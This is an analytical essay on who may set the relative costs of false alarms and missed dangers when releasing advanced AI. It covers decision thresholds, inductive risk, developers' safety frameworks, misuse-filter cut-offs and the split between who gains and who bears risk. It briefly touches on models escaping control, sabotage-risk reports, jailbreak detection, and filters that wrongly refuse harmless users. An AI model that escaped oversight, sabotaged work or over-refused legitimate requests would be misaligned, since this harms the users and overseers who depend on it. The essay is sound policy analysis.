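# Who may set the relative costs of AI false alarms and missed dangers

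## The two errors and what their relative cost decides

Companies that develop advanced AI systems decide whether to release each model. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves worry that some of them could also help criminals attack critical infrastructure, help terrorists acquire biological weapons, or escape human control. Testing before release gives evidence about these dangers but never certainty, so a company can mistakenly hold back a system that would have done no serious harm, or release one that does.

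The right choice depends on the evidence and on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Test results cannot settle that comparison, and people who read the same results may disagree about it. Philosophers of science, statisticians, and regulators of chemicals and nuclear plants have argued since at least the 1940s about who may make such comparisons and by what procedure. Most of the vocabulary comes from them.

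A company cannot avoid the comparison by leaving it unstated. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they start a large training run or release a model. They give the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon with the system's help.

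### False alarms, missed dangers and the threshold

A *false alarm* is the mistake of judging a safe AI system dangerous, so the developer withholds, delays or restricts it unnecessarily. A *missed danger* is the mistake of judging a dangerous system safe enough, so the developer releases it or people use it.

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and its safety team puts the chance that the model is seriously dangerous at 3%. Withholding the model has a 97% chance of being a false alarm, and releasing it has a 3% chance of being a missed danger. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the developer should release the model.

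Now let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. The expected costs of the two options are:

- withholding: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- releasing: *p* × *M*

Withholding is the developer's better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*. The *cost ratio*, *R* = *M*/*F*, is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. In terms of *R*, the developer should withhold when *p*, the probability of danger, is above the *decision threshold*, 1/(1 + *R*).

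| Cost ratio *R* | Decision threshold | Choice for the model at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | release |
| 10 | 9.1% | release |
| 32.3 | 3.0% | no difference |
| 100 | 0.99% | withhold |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | withhold |

The model and the evidence are the same in every row. Two people who agree on the 3% will still disagree about whether to release the model if one uses a ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 100. Discussing the 3% further won't resolve that, but new evidence might. If testing raised the estimate to 20%, both would withhold the model, and if it lowered the estimate to 0.5%, both would release it.

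The formula can also be used to work back from a decision to the relative costs it implies. At a probability of 3%, the break-even ratio is 97/3, or about 32. A developer that releases the model is acting as if a missed danger were less than 32 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one at the company has estimated the ratio.

Courts face the same kind of decision. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* quotes Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1970 that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of convicting the innocent and freeing the guilty. A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. If the juror thinks the two are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough, which is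 the civil standard of "more probable than not".

The formula simplifies by treating danger as a yes-or-no matter and leaving out middle courses such as a limited release. It also adds up *F* and *M* as if one party bore both, when false alarms and missed dangers may harm different people. And it needs a single value for *p*, which the evidence may not support. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should often report a range, because point estimates tend to rest on assumptions they cannot defend. Suppose the evidence showed only that the chance of danger lies between 1% and 8%. A ratio of 10 would still mean release and a ratio of 100 would still mean withhold, since their thresholds fall outside the range. A ratio of 30 would leave the decision open, because its threshold of 3.2% falls inside the range.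 The developer would then need a further rule for acting under uncertainty, and the choice of that rule is partly a matter of values too.

An organisation may decide in advance the conditions under which it will accept a risk, which Koessler and colleagues call *risk acceptance criteria*. One kind is a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits are stated only in terms of harm. Whoever chooses the number weighs the benefits that a stricter limit would sacrifice, but Koessler and colleagues note that the ethical viewpoint behind such criteria is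 seldom made explicit.

### Rudner's argument

The best-known argument that evidence alone cannot settle such choices is in the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others before him had pointed out that scientists have human biases, and that they make a value judgment when they choose which problem to study. Rudner thought these points too weak, because an opponent could reply that they concern what scientists do outside the scientific method, so he looked for a value judgment within the method.

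He argues that scientists make ethical judgments in the course of doing science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner's examples came from industrial quality control. We would want a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. In the terms above, the cost ratio is high for the drug and low for the buckles. Rudner also asked how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that probability was high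 enough, and whether they had consciously faced the problem.

One objection is that the safety team can simply report a probability, say 3%, and let somebody else decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that reporting 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which requires the same judgment about the consequences of error. Richard Jeffrey disagreed, denying in 1956 that scientists should weigh those consequences at all. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion on stronger grounds for scientists who advise policy-makers. For a release decision, though, much of this dispute is about where the judgment is made. Even if the safety team can hand over a probability free of ethical judgment, whoever receives it still has to choose a cost ratio before acting.

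Philosophers now discuss the problem under the name *inductive risk*, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defines it as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis, and she asks scientists to weigh the harm that would follow from the mistake as well. Hempel listed four possible outcomes of a rule for accepting hypotheses. Applied to the hypothesis that a model is safe, they are:

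- accepting it when it is true (releasing a safe model)
- rejecting it when it is false (withholding a dangerous one)
- accepting it when it is false (a missed danger)
- rejecting it when it is true (a false alarm)

Hempel held that the search for an adequate rule has no clear meaning until someone assigns values to all four outcomes. The threshold formula gives the two correct outcomes a value of zero, which is harmless as long as *F* and *M* are differences. *F* is how much worse it is to withhold a safe model than to release it, and *M* is how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to withhold it.

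*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the evaluation of machine learning, using a research challenge in predicting people's life outcomes, where scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may forgo more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude that prediction works well, governments may spend public money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help.

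Economists who study public policy divide the labour in a way compatible with Rudner's point. Manski says that science can describe the consequences of each policy, while values determine what counts as social welfare. He interprets Paul Samuelson, who helped formalise the subject in the 1940s, as leaving those values to society and asking economists only to work out what follows from them. Manski's medical example has the same structure as the release decision. A doctor choosing between monitoring a patient at risk of illness and treating the patient aggressively needs to know how bad the illness would be relative to the side effects.

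### Producer risk and consumer risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette discusses the two errors as they arise with nuclear plants, pesticides and other hazardous technologies. Borrowing C. West Churchman's terms, she calls the risk of rejecting a safe technology *producer risk* and the risk of accepting an unsafe one *consumer risk*. She also calls them industry risk and public risk, since in her view the first error mainly harms industry and the second mainly harms the public. She argues that where the two conflict, the presumption should favour the public.

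The word "consumer" can mislead because a missed danger can also harm people who don't use the AI model. For example, a cyberattack carried out with a model may shut down a hospital whose patients have never used that model. A *risk-bearer* is anyone a missed danger would harm, whether or not they use the model. A *third party* is a risk-bearer who is not a developer, investor or customer.

For any given test, lowering one risk raises the other. Douglas makes the point about statistical tests: the only way to reduce both errors together is to devise a more accurate test, for instance by studying a larger population. An invented comparison shows how the cost ratio enters. Suppose that 3% of a developer's models are dangerous, and that it can use one of two tests:

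- test A flags 10% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones
- test B flags only 2% of safe models but misses 30% of dangerous ones

If the developer withholds whatever its test flags, test B has the lower expected cost at a ratio of 10, and test A does at a ratio of 100. Their expected costs are equal at a ratio of about 13.

A test with lower rates of both false alarms and missed dangers than another is the better choice, whatever the relative cost of the two errors. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and reports both error rates to show how reliably the defence evaluates risk. The defence flagged a smaller share of harmless cases than every rival and avoided the high miss rates of three of them, so it is better than those three at any cost ratio.

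### Why the statistical labels are unsafe

Much of the literature uses the terms "type I" and "type II" errors, or "false positives" and "false negatives". Each term can refer to either a false alarm or a missed danger, depending on the tester's choice of *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test is designed to reject. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one.

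Shrader-Frechette begins from the hypothesis that the technology is safe, so her type I error is a false alarm. Legal Planet's blog post *You're Just Not My Type (of error)* follows the same convention, in which calling a harmless chemical a carcinogen is a type I error, or false positive. If the tester begins from the hypothesis that the chemical is harmful, the labels are reversed, and the type I error is declaring a toxic chemical harmless. Adelman recommends that regulators start from this hypothesis by using equivalence testing, which the US Food and Drug Administration already requires of companies that make generic drugs. In a 1950 textbook, Jerzy Neyman, one of the inventors of modern significance testing, reserved the name "error of the first kind" for whichever mistake the tester thinks more important to avoid, so the label itself depends on a value judgment.

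Even careful writers use the terms for the two errors inconsistently, sometimes within a few pages. Shrader-Frechette first uses "false positive" to mean asserting an effect that does not exist, and three pages later to mean judging an unsafe technology acceptable. In Adelman's article, a bracketed gloss on a quotation equates type I error with wrongly deciding that something is benign, and the next paragraph equates it with overregulation. In AI security, as in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, "false positive" usually means a harmless case that a defence flags as risky, which corresponds to a false alarm.

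A decision threshold of 9.1% or 0.99% applies to the probability that the model is dangerous, so it cannot be compared directly with the 5% level at which researchers often call a result significant. The significance level, as Adelman explains, concerns how probable the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, and it does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. Failing to find a significant danger is also not evidence of safety. Adelman cites a comparison with someone who looks briefly round a messy garage, finds no pliers and concludes that there are none.

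### Four candidates for setting the ratio

The evidence doesn't determine *R*, so somebody has to choose it. Shrader-Frechette describes the two extremes of the older debate. Some people hold that only technical experts can judge rationally whether a risk is acceptable, and others hold that only the potential victims can. For AI, there are four main candidates to choose *R*.

- **Developers** could set the ratio themselves, as part of the release decisions they already make.
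- **Experts**, meaning specialists and regulators, could set it by technical judgment or cost-benefit analysis, a view called the *expert account*.
- **Democratic bodies** could set it through elections, legislation or public deliberation, which is the *democratic account*.
- **Risk-bearers** could set it, in the sense that a developer may expose them to danger only on terms that they accept or could reasonably accept, which is the *consent account*.

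## How AI developers set the costs today

AI developers set the relative costs of false alarms and missed dangers by deciding which models to release and on what terms. They rarely put a number on the ratio. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found none that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

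An outsider can still estimate the ratio from a company's decisions. Suppose a company releases a model that it thinks has a 1% chance of being seriously dangerous, and later withholds one that it puts at 3%. By the threshold formula, the release implies a ratio below 99 and the withholding implies a ratio above about 32. The company's ratio is therefore between about 32 and 99, as long as a false alarm would have cost it about the same in both cases.

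This method needs probabilities, but companies mostly describe their risks in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes some risks as "low" and some outcomes as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely" in the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026). Readers can't calculate a ratio from those words, so they have to look for it in the rules a company follows when it judges a model.

Companies publish these rules in *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The other companies' wording below comes from the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which they may have revised since.

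### Which dangers count

A company first has to decide which harms its framework covers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would therefore be above xAI's threshold and below OpenAI's. When a company applies its framework, a harm below the threshold adds nothing to *M*, the cost of a missed danger, although other rules may cover it. Anthropic, for example, deals with lesser harms through its usage policy.

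Leaving out a whole category of risk has the same effect. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or replicating themselves. It said it did so because studies of these risks were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", so it treated weak evidence of danger as a reason to do less.

Within the categories it covers, a company sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, since rapid progress could outrun safety work. Anthropic's requires AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. OpenAI's example is a new generation of models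 arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If the two baselines were the same, a threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The wording of a threshold can shift the balance between false alarms and missed dangers without any mention of costs. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its research threshold to settle whether it would be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall rate level. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the trend might then continue rather than accelerate. This narrower definition makes a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely, as would assigning a lower cost to missed dangers relative to false alarms.

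Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are thresholds that mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", a phrase the company did not define. For the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company described its levels as exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

### How much doubt counts as danger

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the earlier example, the chance of danger lay between 1% and 8%, and the threshold was 3.2%. A company that must rule out danger before release would withhold that model because the chance could be as high as 8%, while a company that withholds only models it has shown to be dangerous would release it. A company that "cannot rule out" a capability and therefore treats the model as dangerous has chosen to accept more false alarms.

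Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. The rule became harder to satisfy as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote on its policy page that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It added that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The company took a less restrictive precaution than withholding the model and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had already promised such reports for all later frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

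Three documents from November 2026 show how much the treatment of doubt matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

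Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall progress. But Anthropic was unsure whether its existing model had crossed the threshold and concluded that it had not, while METR thought it plausible that earlier models had. The company's threshold covers progress that it observes or *expects*, which let it raise the alarm before any single model justified doing so.

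A company has a reason to decide uncertain cases in its own favour when an alarm is expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

A company can also decide how much doubt to tolerate by using a *safety margin*, which means tightening its safeguards while a model is still below the dangerous level. Every model within the margin is a false alarm, which the company accepts in case its tests have underestimated a model. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to cover further scaling of its models. The company found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques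 could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance. Without a fixed margin, outsiders can't tell how much extra caution the company is applying.

### The cut-offs of misuse filters

Companies also weigh false alarms against missed dangers after release, through filters that block some requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, machine-learning models that score requests and answers for signs of misuse such as help with biological weapons. Someone has to choose the score above which the system blocks an answer. A lower cut-off stops more people who want to build weapons but also refuses more biology students.

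A filter's cut-off implies a ratio between how bad its designers consider a missed danger and how bad they consider a false alarm. If a filter blocks every request that has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of belonging to a weapons project, its designers are treating a missed weapons request as about 999 times as bad as a wrongly refused harmless one. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which is consistent with keeping the same ratio. The chance that a vetted laboratory is building a weapon might be 1 in 100,000, so its requests would fall below the cut-off.

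To work out a real filter's ratio, an outsider would need to know how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it misses misuse. The targets that companies publish tend to concern misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past the filters) at least as well as the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme, and the company announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal with an automated system. A company that measured only jailbreaks could improve its results by refusing more requests. Even on misuse, Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

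According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed aggressive filtering of biology requests among decisions that were costly for the company. This suggests that Anthropic considers a missed biological weapons danger much worse than a false alarm, but outsiders can't tell how much worse without refusal rates.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

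Some frameworks let a company judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 3% if the company releases its model and 2.5% if it doesn't, because similar models are already on sale. At a cost ratio of 100, the decision threshold is 0.99%, so a company that looks at the total risk would withhold the model, and one that looks only at the added 0.5 percentage points would release it.

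A good argument for the second approach is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that the model itself would have added, so only that harm should count towards *M*. But if six companies in turn each add half a point, the total rises by three points without any of them crossing the threshold by its own count. Stelling and colleagues found clauses allowing comparisons with competitors in the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry. Meta set a similar test, promising to stop development only for models that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.

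Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed it to relax its own safeguards. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had released a model with dangerous capabilities and no equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. In version 3, Anthropic instead separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

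What Anthropic promises therefore depends on its competitors. All of the promises except the one about copying a better safeguard apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
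| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

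In the last situation, Anthropic promises to do less because of a rival's choices, even though the danger may be just as large. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible scaling policy v3* that the new version moved away from "hard commitments". He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and was responsible for giving people the impression that it was binding.

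Anthropic can still be more cautious than its policy requires, as it was in November 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a different measure. On either account, Anthropic accepted a delay that its written commitments did not clearly require, and it could have decided otherwise.

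### Who signs off

The people who apply these rules mostly work for the company.

| Company | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, see the decision afterwards. Both must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role. |
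| OpenAI (2025) | The company's leadership, usually on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | The framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it | The company does not explain whether those bodies advise or oversee. |

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

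Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a report in advance if the report makes comparisons with rivals. It also invites outside reviewers such as METR, who can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. Anthropic thinks this arrangement falls short, and writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate.

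### What outsiders contribute

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to define those thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. The companies decide who is trusted and when a government's input is appropriate, and the public has no defined role.

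The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it first choose their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must write down and justify these criteria, allow a safety margin when they apply them, and then submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

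Stelling and colleagues tested what companies had committed to in practice. They scored each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks after Seoul from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers first scored each part, and two others checked the results for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

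One criterion was whether developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available" when they set their tolerance for risk. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI all scored 0%. Google DeepMind's score was generous, since it rested on references to "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums", neither of which is a regulator or the public. All twelve companies also scored 0% on justifying departures from the levels of risk that other industries accept.

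These scores measure written commitments, so a company may have consulted people without promising to. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Full marks for outside consultation would have added less than one percentage point to a company's overall score. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Version 3.4 gives outside reviewers a larger role, but the reviewers comment on Anthropic's evidence and reasoning and don't choose how much risk is acceptable.

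### Altman's remark and the Mythos decision

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening", though he excluded catastrophic risks. In the formula's terms, he favours a low cost ratio for ordinary harms and a much higher one for catastrophes. If he drew the line between them where OpenAI's 2025 framework does, the low ratio would apply to an attack that killed several hundred people.

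Anthropic had leaned the other way in April 2026, when it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting access is a middle course between general release and withholding, so the implied ratio is harder to infer. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance of serious danger at 3%. If restricting access removed all the danger and lost only half the benefit of release, it would be worthwhile at any ratio above about 16. Withholding the model completely would require a ratio above about 32.

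Anthropic may also have had other reasons to delay Mythos. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei lists the delay among the choices that cost the company most, while admitting that people could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz doubts that any was a scheme, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of the choices. If the delay was one of those, it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic weighs a missed danger against a false alarm.

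Altman's remark and Anthropic's decision don't strictly conflict, since someone could accept ordinary harms and still restrict a model that might cause a catastrophe. But they show the two companies leaning towards different errors. Neither company's framework requires agreement from a regulator or from the people a missed danger would harm.

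## Who gains from release and who bears the missed dangers

Critics often complain that AI companies gain most from releasing a model while other people bear the danger. If so, developers, who currently set the cost ratio, have a reason to set it too low. The complaint combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Hansson's ethical risk analysis

An ordinary risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this leaves out ethical matters such as justice and the relationships between the people involved. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a second analysis to supplement the first. It has three steps:

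1. Identify the people concerned and sort them by role: whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. One person can have more than one role.
2. Classify the roles in more detail and look for combinations of them that are ethically problematic.
3. Assess the ethical issues further, by weighing each individual's risks against that individual's benefits and by examining distribution, rights and power.

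One troubling case is when the people who decide also benefit but are not exposed to the dangers, because they have no selfish reason to be careful. Another is when people are exposed to the dangers but neither benefit nor have a say in the decision.

Suppose a developer releases a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Programmers can use it to repair the flaws, and criminals can use it to exploit them.

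| Group | Decides on the release? | Gains from it? | Would a missed danger harm them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's founders | Yes | Yes, mainly through the value of their shares | Yes, as shareholders and as members of the public |
| Other investors | Rarely, since founders may control the votes | Yes, if the share price rises | Yes, up to the amount they invested, and as members of the public |
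| Paying users | No, though they can cancel | Yes, if the model is worth more to them than its price | Yes, if criminals attack systems they rely on |
| Non-users | No | Indirectly, if at all | Yes, in the same way as users |
| Maintainers of shared software | No | Perhaps, if they use the model to find flaws first | Yes, and criminals may target them early |
| People not yet born | No | Perhaps, through discoveries that last | Only if the harm lasts |

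Any of these groups that both decides and gains also bears some of the danger. The founders use banks and hospitals too, and an attack could ruin their company's reputation. Their position is still troubling because their gain may be out of proportion to their exposure. Maintainers of shared software, which many other programs depend on, are in nearly the opposite position. They may gain a little, but they are heavily exposed and have no say.

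Hansson's third step asks whether the release is acceptable for people in each position. An invented example shows why he looks at individuals as well as totals. Suppose 100 million users each gain $100 from the model, and 10,000 maintainers each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The users gain $10 billion in total and the maintainers' expected losses total $100 million, so a cost-benefit analysis would strongly favour release. But each maintainer has an expected loss of $10,000 and, unless they gain something else from the model, would be better off without it.

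The maintainers may also have a right to refuse. Shrader-Frechette argues that putting one group at greater risk for the benefit of others, without compensation or a good reason, violates that group's rights to life and bodily security. She doesn't count efficiency as a good reason, and she puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people unequally. Her argument applies most clearly when an attack could injure people, for example by shutting down a hospital. It's less clear how far it covers a maintainer who would lose only money or time.

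Even investors who can't control an AI company have more power than maintainers do. Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock market listing contained about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anyone who thought the risks too high could decline to buy the shares, but a hospital patient who read the same pages couldn't opt out of an attack on the hospital.

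### What developers gain

Anthropic became the first developer of the most advanced AI models to sell shares to the public, in November 2026, so outsiders can now learn a good deal about who profits from it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $20 billion each.

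Anthropic's investors and employees also gained. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors, so some members of the public now also have a stake in its releases (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

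Anthropic has made little profit so far. The Tech Portal reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company's reported net loss of $104 billion over the nine months mainly reflects an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The founders and investors have therefore gained mostly from the share price, which depends on what buyers expect from future models. If delaying a model lowered the price by 1%, the founders together would lose about $1.5 billion.

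A delay could also be expensive for Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic will probably owe much of this whether or not it releases its next model on time, so withholding a safe model would cost it revenue without saving much money.

Share ownership gives the founders a reason to avoid missed dangers too. They must wait up to 365 days before selling, and a serious accident in that time could destroy much of their wealth. But shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. International Business Times, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic told investors it might be unable to get insurance for a catastrophic AI incident because the damages could be so large. If an incident did $5 trillion of damage and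 the company was worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest.

Amodei has promised that these incentives won't affect safety. After the listing, he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Part of the gain may also go to other people. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company's filing gives 5% of its shares to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", which would be worth over $50 billion at the offer price. That would leave the founders' own incentives unchanged.

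### What users gain

Economists have found that innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. The best-known estimate is William Nordhaus's, published in 2004. According to *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), he found that innovators kept around 3% of society's total gain from the major new technologies of about 1950 to 2000. Other writers often quote his figure as about 2%. On either figure, other people gained more than thirty dollars for every dollar innovators kept.

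Estimates for AI suggest something similar. They measure *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most that someone would pay for a product and what it costs them. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by two of the same researchers, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put Americans' surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. In a set of slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over twelve months. On these figures, consumers received about 93% of the combined $104 billion.

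In 2026 the team published a fuller version. They asked about 2,000 American users of AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for one month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. From the share who refused each amount, the team estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to give up a month's access, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, updates this figure to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

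I would expect the true gap between users' and developers' gains to be smaller than the 2026 paper suggests.

The paper compares a surplus for early 2026 with revenue of $14.2 billion, a forecast for 2025 that the research firm Gartner published in July of that year. Revenue has grown quickly since. People's answers about a hypothetical payment may also differ from what they would do if the choice were real.

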